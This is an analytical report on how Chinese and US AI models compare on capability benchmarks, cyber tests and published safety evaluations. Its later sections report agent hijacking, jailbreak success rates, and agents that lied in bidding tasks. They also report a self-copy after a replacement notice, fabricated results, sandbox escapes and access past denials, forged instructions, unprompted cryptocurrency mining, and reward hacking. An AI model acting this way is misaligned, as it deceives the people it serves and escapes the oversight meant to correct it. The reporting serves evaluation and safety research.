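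The choice of prompt can affect a model's score. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks the model for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level. Without it, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. On one of the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. If CAISI had left out the prompt and Opus's score had stayed the same, GLM-5.2 would have come second.

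In agent tests, the result also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and read their output. According to handyai's *Model Drop*, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. CAISI measured 74%. CAISI says its results on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, scaffold and token limit, so the gap doesn't suggest that DeepSeek inflated its score. Opus 4.6 scored 79% under CAISI's conditions, and comparing that figure with DeepSeek's 80.6% would wrongly put V4 ahead.

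The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. DeepSeek labels many of its results "Pass@1", meaning they measure success on a single attempt, so the number of attempts is unlikely to distort the scores in its tables.

A limit on tokens has the opposite effect, because it stops a model that uses many tokens before it finishes. CAISI uses a weighted budget in which each output token counts in full, each new input token counts 23%, and every token the model reads, including those it rereads, counts another 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 tokens of files. If it rereads its history at each step, its total input might reach 20 million tokens. The weighted total would be 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000, or 715,000. That exceeds CAISI's limit of 500,000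 for SWE-bench Verified, but not its limit of one million for longer tasks. A developer that tested the same model without a limit could honestly report a higher score.

Developers also choose which rival models to include in their tables. In September, DeepSeek reported that V4.1-Flash had surpassed "leading proprietary models" on a programming test called Deep-SWE, scoring 74.2% against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek did not include Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched in June. It also claimed a new record for open models on cybersecurity tasks, but it gave no score for Kimi K3 on one of the tests, SEC-Bench Pro.

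Leaked test questions can inflate scores as well, as they probably did for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500. A lab can also raise its scores without a leak, by training on tasks similar to the benchmark's. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at many labs, which buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. It treats GLM-5.3's published scores as genuine but says the model is probably narrower than its US rivals. If so, outsiders could confirm every score and still find the model disappointing on other work.

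### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tried to remove several of these sources of distortion. It chose nine benchmarks in five domains before testing V4, so it could not drop one after seeing the result. It ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning.

Two of the nine benchmarks use questions that are not public. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden checks the new version passes. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports record scores only on its non-public sets, to reduce the risk that developers have tuned their models to the questions.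 At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle without training, so a low score can't be due to impossible puzzles.

CAISI also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests, GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts. DeepSeek had reported 90.1%, and CAISI got 90%. CAISI's score would probably have been lower if it had loaded the weights incorrectly or cut off the model's reasoning. But GPQA-Diamond requires no tools, so it would not reveal a problem in how V4 worked with CAISI's scaffold.

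The table shows CAISI's results for V4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison:

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
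| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All five | Combined score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 and Opus 4.6 are one point apart on GPQA-Diamond, less than the margin of error. Opus leads by 16 points on PortBench. CAISI later gave V4's PortBench score a standard error of 5.4 points, so Opus's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

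V4 trails by 16 or 17 points on the two non-public tests and beats Opus 4.6 on four of the seven public ones, possibly because it has seen the public questions. But V4 also trails by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking challenges, although CAISI estimated that score from only some of the challenges. V4 could simply be better at exam questions than at long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. Because the nine tests are all different, their results can't show which explanation is right. To find out, an evaluator would need equally difficult public and secret versions of the same test.

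DeepSeek's own conclusions were also more modest than CAISI's summary suggests. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* reports that DeepSeek described V4 as "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and put its development about three to six months behind the frontier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek considered V4's reasoning and agent skills comparable to those of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, both about half a year old.

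DeepSeek published unfavourable scores too. V4 led on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 93.5% against 88.8% for Opus 4.6. But *The Gap Closes Again*, by trilogyai, points out that V4 trailed GPT-5.4 on the agent test Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 67.9% against 75.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the factual test SimpleQA-Verified, with 57.9% against 75.6%. CAISI inferred a two-month lag from DeepSeek's scores, while DeepSeek's written estimate was three to six months.

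### How CAISI combines the scores

To get a single number for each model, CAISI uses a method based on **item response theory**, which psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task at the same time. In the version CAISI chose, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

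This is the logistic function, in which a model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance approaches 100% the further ability rises above difficulty, and 0% the further it falls below. CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some of them older ones outside the set of nine. The method gives a model more credit for solving tasks that most others fail, and it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

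CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of three to one. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, a difference of 199 points:

ratio of odds = 3^(199 ÷ 200) ≈ 3

Opus 4.6's odds of solving a task are about three times V4's, so if V4 has a 50% chance, Opus has about a 75% chance, and if V4 has a 90% chance, Opus has about 96%. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5 and turns a 50% chance into 93%. CAISI gives margins of error of 28 points for V4 and 27 for Opus. If these errors are independent, the true ratio of Opus's odds to V4's is probably between 2.4 and 3.7.

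None of the nine benchmarks shows a threefold difference in odds between V4 and Opus 4.6. On ARC-AGI-2, where V4 trails furthest, the raw percentages imply a ratio of only two. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, which can make a large difference in ability look modest in the overall percentage. Suppose V4 has a 95% chance on one task, 50% on a second and 5% on a third, for an average of 50%. Tripling the odds on each raises the chances to about 98%, 75% and 14%, for an average of 62%.

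The formula assumes that a single ability number describes a model in every subject. V4 doesn't fit that assumption well, since it did better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and much worse on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI says it chose the formula because it is simple and predicts results well. CAISI leaves open how PortBench fits in, because the formula is designed for tasks that a model either solves or fails, while PortBench awards partial scores.

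### Objections to the evaluation

Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench or check its questions for mistakes, or for any tools or programming languages that suit US models. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would help but could not replace access to the tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 result is some reassurance, because a separate organisation wrote those puzzles and V4 trailed by about as much on them. The hacking test is public, so anyone can check that result.

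Secret test questions may also be more likely to leak to US developers than to Chinese ones. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so the questions left its servers only when it tested the US models. There is no evidence that any US company kept the questions or trained on them, and contracts may forbid it. But if questions leaked this way, US models would benefit.

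CAISI's evaluations can also be questioned on political grounds, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce and the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. The department released CAISI's first study of DeepSeek in September 2025. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own.

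CAISI's published results are some evidence against outright bias, since an agency that only wanted to make US companies look good would have had little reason to publish results that favored DeepSeek. These include the four tests on which V4 beat Opus 4.6. In 2025 CAISI had found that a US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance, but it found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the US model it chose for comparison. Across the seven tests, V4's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

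Choosing the tests in advance doesn't completely solve the problem. CAISI already knew from its 2025 study that DeepSeek's models trailed most in software engineering and cyber tasks, which are two of the five domains. A security agency has good reasons to care about both, but another evaluator might have picked languages, long documents or writing. To illustrate the contrast with DeepSeek's figures, CAISI also charted only tests on which V4 trailed, leaving the others to the full table.

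CAISI's weighting of the benchmarks also affects the result. When it fitted the formula, it gave each domain the same weight and divided that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each the only one of the nine benchmarks in their domain, so each counts far more than any single mathematics test. V4 is 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 in a simple average of the nine benchmarks, and 7.7 points behind if the five domains count equally. Someone who needs a model only for mathematics would rank V4 first. Neither weighting is wrong, but the eight-month lag applies to CAISI's mix of tasks.

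### The size of the gap between the US and China

The Decoder contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the US lead growing, with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap stayed roughly constant. In its written findings, CAISI says only that the US frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. A lag that stays constant in months can still grow in points if progress is accelerating. An eight-month lag amounts to 20 points if US models improve by 30 points a year, and to 40 points if they improve by 60.

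The two organisations also measure different skills. Scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and fairly short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and considers the index more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. Scaling01 prefers the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory. Epoch estimates a second value for each benchmark, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

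Scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of the Epoch index. The preliminary Epoch score is not fully independent, because scaling01 computed it partly from Moonshot's own results.

These figures measure how long ago US models reached K3's current level. Estimating how long China will need to match today's best US model requires a forecast. Scaling01 projected from trend lines that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after that model's launch.

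Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The underlying scores are less precise than these figures suggest. Epoch gave DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, a score of 144.6, with an uncertainty range of about 141 to 147. The low end matches OpenAI's o3-mini, released ten months earlier, and the high end is close to xAI's Grok 4, released less than five months earlier. Epoch also reports that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, but that comparison groups models by whether their weights are open, not by country.

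Later estimates don't settle whether the gap is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, reports that Epoch put the gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months, which is two months less than for V4.

| Chinese model | Who estimated | Basis | Months behind |
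|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Its own judgement | 3–6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Combined score | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined score | About 6 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Preliminary Epoch index | 4.4–5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Comparison with Opus 5.5 | 6–7 |

Z.ai had presented GLM-5.2 more favourably than CAISI did, placing its programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 87.1%. CAISI still judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The evaluation included no ARC-AGI-2 result, so PortBench was its only capability test with secret questions.

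Scores from different dates may not be comparable if the evaluator has changed its method. In June, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gave GLM-5.2's score on the Artificial Analysis index as 51, five points behind Opus 4.8. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, a gap of 18. Kimi's score was also well below the 60 that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports for GLM-5.3 in August. This was because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, not because Chinese models had got worse. It had added a test of how often a model makes things up, on which Chinese models did somewhat worse. US companies had also released stronger models, and these totals don't show how much each change widened the gap.

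In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), that the performance gap between Chinese and US AI had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage like this means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. On CAISI's figures, V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by either 1 or 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

Newer Chinese models have received less thorough independent testing than V4. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber skills, and its overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, so for about two weeks after launch outsiders could test the model only through the company's own services.

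*DAYJOB*, a test of tax work by Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI labs, includes several of the newer models. DeepSeek's October update of V4.1-Flash passed 1.2% of attempts, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4% and Kimi K3 passed none. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest score, 10.8%. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria, so a model that met 90% of them every time would score zero. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.8%, and France's Mistral Large 4 scored zero. The test shows that none of these models can do the work reliably, but it is too hard to show how far apart the weaker ones are.

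### What outsiders can rerun

Anyone with suitable hardware can check much of CAISI's work on V4, because the weights and seven of the nine benchmarks are public. CAISI used a standard agent from the evaluation software Inspect and published its token limits. A university group could repeat the hacking test with the same token limit, then double the limit to see whether V4 had been running out of tokens. It could also run SWE-bench Verified with another scaffold to see how much of the difference between 74% and 80.6% comes from the software around the model.

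Researchers who have downloaded the weights can repeat the evaluation even though DeepSeek has withdrawn V4 Pro from its API. They would need to report which version of the weights they ran, because developers often compress weights to save memory. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a compressed version that Z.ai seemed to serve to customers. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores to check that compression had not noticeably worsened the model's performance.

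CAISI's results for US models are harder to repeat. Outsiders can test Opus 4.6 only while Anthropic offers it. And in the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the US models that lacked some of their usual safeguards and that ordinary customers can't get. A group that repeated CAISI's public tests could therefore confirm how well a Chinese model performed, but might not be able to confirm how far it was behind the US models.

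## Safety tests and incidents: what is published and who else has tested

Safety tests check for harm a model could do, either by helping someone with bad intentions or by acting against its instructions. Chinese labs publish few safety test results, so outsiders rely mainly on tests by the US and British governments and several Chinese institutes, and on what the labs choose to say about mishaps during training.

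### What a useful safety result contains

Suppose a lab announces that its new model poses little cyber risk. A bank that wants to run the model needs to know which version the lab tested. It also needs to know which threat the lab considered, because a model that can't help an expert break into a well-defended network might still help a beginner write a convincing scam. The lab should describe its test tasks and scoring, and report the result with a comparison, such as the score of a human expert or an older model.

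Readers also need to know how hard the lab tried to bring out the model's abilities, a process researchers call **elicitation**. A model that fails a task on its first attempt may succeed with more time, better tools or its safeguards switched off, so a low score means little unless the testers made a serious effort. Finally, the lab should say what it decided because of the result, such as whether to release the model as planned, add safeguards or hold something back.

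In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the dangerous-capability tests that seven companies had published for their flagship models. Anthropic gave the most detail, in its system card for Claude 4 Opus. It reported more than ten evaluations on chemical and biological weapons alone, and compared the results with those of people and other models. Anthropic concluded that the model might be able to help someone develop such weapons and therefore needed stricter safeguards. The table summarises the comparison. "Scheming" covers tests of whether a model would deceive people or get around their oversight.

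| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus (Anthropic) | Results | Results | Results | Results |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Results | Results | Results | Results |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Results | Results | Results | Results from outside testers |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Mentioned, no figures | Mentioned, no figures | None | None |
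| Grok 3 (xAI) | None | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | None | None | None |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu, now Z.ai) | None | None | None | None |

DeepSeek's 22-page paper on R1 contained no safety evaluations at that point. Zhipu's report on GLM-4 had one page of them, which covered none of these four threats. xAI did no better than either company.

### How the Chinese disclosures compare

DeepSeek published its fullest safety report with the Nature version of the R1 paper in September 2025. It tested a named model, R1, on public benchmarks and its own questions, in several languages, and tried jailbreaks. DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with the filter used on DeepSeek's chatbot service. People who download the weights don't get the filter, so only the conclusion about R1 alone applies to them.

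The tests mainly show how often R1 gives a harmful answer, but not how much its answers would help someone build a weapon or attack a network, which the institute examined in its comparison. The results also came eight months after R1's weights became public, too late to affect the release.

Moonshot's cyber result for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closer to the standard because it names the model and the threat, includes a comparison, and reports a decision to remove training data. But the test was internal, and outsiders can't judge its tasks or elicitation. Removing the data also had a limited effect. The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solves 81% of the problems.

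Colville reports that in late September 2026, Alibaba's AI business group published a test of whether Qwen3.8 and models from Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic would try to leave a sandbox to find the answers to a task. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try, and Qwen3.8 also made attempts. Alibaba benefits if a competitor comes last, but it had little to gain from reporting its own model's attempts, which makes that part more credible. The researchers didn't measure whether any attempt succeeded, so the test shows the models' tendencies but doesn't establish how dangerous they are.

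### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

Labs may have run far more safety tests than they have published. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing one unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks (severe dangers that the most capable AI systems might pose) but had not published the results.

This is a stated claim, and weak even for one, because DeepSeek has not made it under its own name. Mint also reports the company's public statements about safety testing. These make the newspaper's account more plausible, but a company that tested only for insults and banned political content could say the same.

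Even if the source is right, outsiders can't tell whether the results were reassuring, because a lab could have kept quiet whatever it found. To make the claim checkable, DeepSeek would have to name the models and publish the tasks, scores and dates. Other groups could then repeat the tests on the open weights, and the dates would show whether DeepSeek had the results before it decided to release those weights.

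### CAISI's tests of hijacking and harmful requests

CAISI's first study of DeepSeek, from September 2025, covered security as well as performance. It compared R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1 with four US models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

One set of tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an agent encounters malicious instructions while it works and follows them instead of its user's. NIST reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

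A company can't work out from a ratio alone how often its agent would go wrong. If the baseline rate is 1%, a twelvefold increase brings it to 12%, which careful supervision might handle, but a baseline of 7% would rise to 84% and make the agent unusable around untrusted text. The result is still a good reason to limit what agents running on R1-0528 can access.

In CAISI's tests, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. A few ambiguous answers could not explain so large a gap, though CAISI has political reasons to publicise it. The China Media Project's experience with R1 is consistent with this result, and DeepSeek acknowledges in the Nature paper that jailbreaks can make the model produce dangerous content.

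Both findings concern models from 2025. DeepSeek changed its post-training method for V4, so a company choosing a model today would have to run the tests again.

### How far open models trail in cyber skills

A security agency also wants to know how capable a model is when it does not refuse a request. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) addressed this in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered candidates for the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at release.

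The institute gave each model 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

It then ran the models on **cyber ranges**, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The one it describes in most detail, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model released just under seven months earlier.

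The institute summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, but this understates V4 Pro's lag on The Last Ones. V4 Pro did worse on that test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the leading models for cyber tasks, so it was more than seven months behind. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking skills.

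The estimate probably understates the open models' abilities slightly, since the testers made no special effort to optimise them. It also can't be used to predict when open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, closed models that were unusually large advances in April 2026. Safeguards hardly affected the measurements. V4 Pro refused a few tasks at first, but the testers still completed their work.

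A lag in ability may also matter less when a model is cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. But repetition helps only with tasks the model can sometimes complete, and each failure on a real network might alert defenders.

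### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on July 23, before anyone could download the model, which is rare for a government test.

The agencies used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, with credit for partial progress. The percentages in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

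| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, someone who ran the attack ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

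A real network would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had built in for the attacker. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and provides the initial access.

K3's safeguards did not block any of this work. The testers switched off the US companies' system-level safeguards to measure what those models can do, but the public versions have them on. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer would get. A criminal without special access might find K3 more useful than a stronger US model that refuses to help.

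K3 does much better on general benchmarks than on cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such answers would teach a model little about hacking. But K3 would probably show the same gap if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber training, so the scores are poor evidence for the accusation.

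The agencies call the assessment preliminary and say the way K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They did not report on biological risks or on whether K3 would deceive its operators.

### Chinese evaluators

Several Chinese institutions test for the same dangers, and some of their work is broader than the two governments'. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also develops its own models, covered seven areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The areas included cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to another computer.

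The laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow line is an early warning, while a red line marks an unacceptable outcome. In July 2025 it found that no recent frontier model had crossed a red line, and none had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, used more complex cyber scenarios and proposed ways to reduce the risks. The five areas it lists no longer include biological and chemical risks.

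Both versions summarise their main findings by type of risk, without singling out any company. That suits a study of the whole field but makes the findings less useful to a customer of one company. The laboratory is also in an awkward position because it competes with other developers and depends on a government that wants Chinese AI to succeed.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, runs a monitoring platform that tests models repeatedly, which can reveal trends that a single evaluation would miss. At its launch in 2025, the platform covered models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. It tracks risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while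 safety against loss of control was stagnating.

In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The post list of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* shows that version 2.0 of the platform had launched in July. Anyone comparing the figures with earlier ones should therefore check how much of the increase comes from changes in the tests.

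Concordia describes itself as independent, but it works closely with some developers. It wrote its general risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory. In November 2026 it published a second framework with Z.ai, for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai. The collaboration may give Concordia a better understanding of how labs work and some influence over them. It also gives Concordia a reason to avoid embarrassing a partner, so its ratings of Z.ai's models would be more credible if another group reproduced them.

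The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) has fewer visible ties to developers. Its researchers published their own set of tests in February 2026. The paper, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lists 21 contributors from the institute, a Beijing government-designated laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university, and a group called Long-term AI. None gives a commercial model developer as an affiliation.

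The institute is independent of the labs but not of the state, since it works under the Beijing city government. Its director, Zeng Yi, has still taken positions AI companies may not welcome. In September 2026 he argued in a Communist Party newspaper that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until scientists can guarantee control over it.

CAICT, the government research institute, has published ratings for particular model families. ChinAI reports that in July 2025 CAICT rated two DeepSeek, nine Qwen and four GLM models, and that it assessed how they handled programming, among other things. It rated two of the 15 as high risk, nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable". CAICT and Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, also tested R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

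Such tests reflect Beijing's concern with content more than foreign governments' concern with weapons, but that has begun to change. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a benchmark CAICT released in February 2026 adds tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, which has an interest in promoting the companies CAICT rates, but the two high-risk ratings show that it doesn't approve every model.

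### Deceptive agents and the review of Kimi

Reuters gathered much of the research on Chinese agents in autumn 2026. It examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. The Straits Times published the findings in *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

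In one experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents bid for simulated contracts. Each agent had information on what its product could do and what the customer wanted. The agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88% with Moonshot's Kimi K2. US models behaved similarly.

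Reuters adds that deception increased by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents had learned from earlier rounds. The percentages above can't be the starting point for that increase, since adding 20 points to any of them would give more than 100%. Either they already include the increase or it refers to another measure. The main finding, that the agents often lied to win, holds either way.

Fudan University researchers reported in March 2025 that an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct copied itself to another computing environment, without being told to, after it came across information that it would be replaced. In a separate study, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents broken tools and missing files. Agents running on both Chinese and US models guessed, simulated results or fabricated files instead of reporting failure.

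Most of these were controlled experiments, and researchers designed many of them to provoke failures. They show that the models can behave this way, but not how often they do so when customers use them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, told Reuters that the Chinese examples were not particularly dangerous at current levels of ability. He expects such misbehaviour to become harder to handle as agents improve.

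In July 2026 the British security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and obtained advice on biological weapons and assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, says that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later. Moonshot made contact only after the BBC approached it in September, and then began an internal review.

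Mindgard sells security testing and benefits from publicity. 24 Chasa's *Китайски AI модел е дал инструкции за биологични оръжия и убийства* notes that the company did not establish whether the advice would work in practice. The case is good evidence that the safeguards failed, but it only weakly supports the claim that Kimi could help someone build a weapon.

Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. It gave no figure or description of the tests, so outsiders cannot verify the claim. The claim could still be true, because a model that refuses nearly every direct request may answer after a jailbreak. Moonshot could clear this up by publishing refusal rates with and without jailbreaks for both models. Its slow reply is a separate problem, since outside testing improves safety only if someone at the lab reads the report.

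### What the labs' papers admit about training

The public learns what happens while a lab trains a model largely from a few passages in the lab's technical papers, because experiments by outsiders can't show it. Many of these passages describe reward hacking, which DeepSeek had also tried to limit in R1. Colville surveyed the papers that Chinese labs published in 2026 and found that all of these labs were struggling with reward hacking, as US labs are.

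DeepSeek has disclosed the most about incidents. Its agents looked for answers outside the test environment and reached GitHub through other channels after the system had denied them access. They also brought down internal systems and tried to forge official instructions. DeepSeek said in September that it had tightened access controls in response, according to Reuters. Xiaomi and Z.ai report milder cases, in which agents used network access that their sandboxes already allowed. Moonshot says Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training.

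The developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it had connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to do either. Security systems detected and stopped the activity.

In a survey, Colville found no paper in which an agent had escaped a properly secured sandbox or caused a security incident in someone else's systems. MiniMax's later account of M4's sandbox escape goes further than anything in that survey. Before M4, Colville considered MiniMax the most opaque of the labs because it wrote openly about reward hacking in mathematics but did not say whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes.

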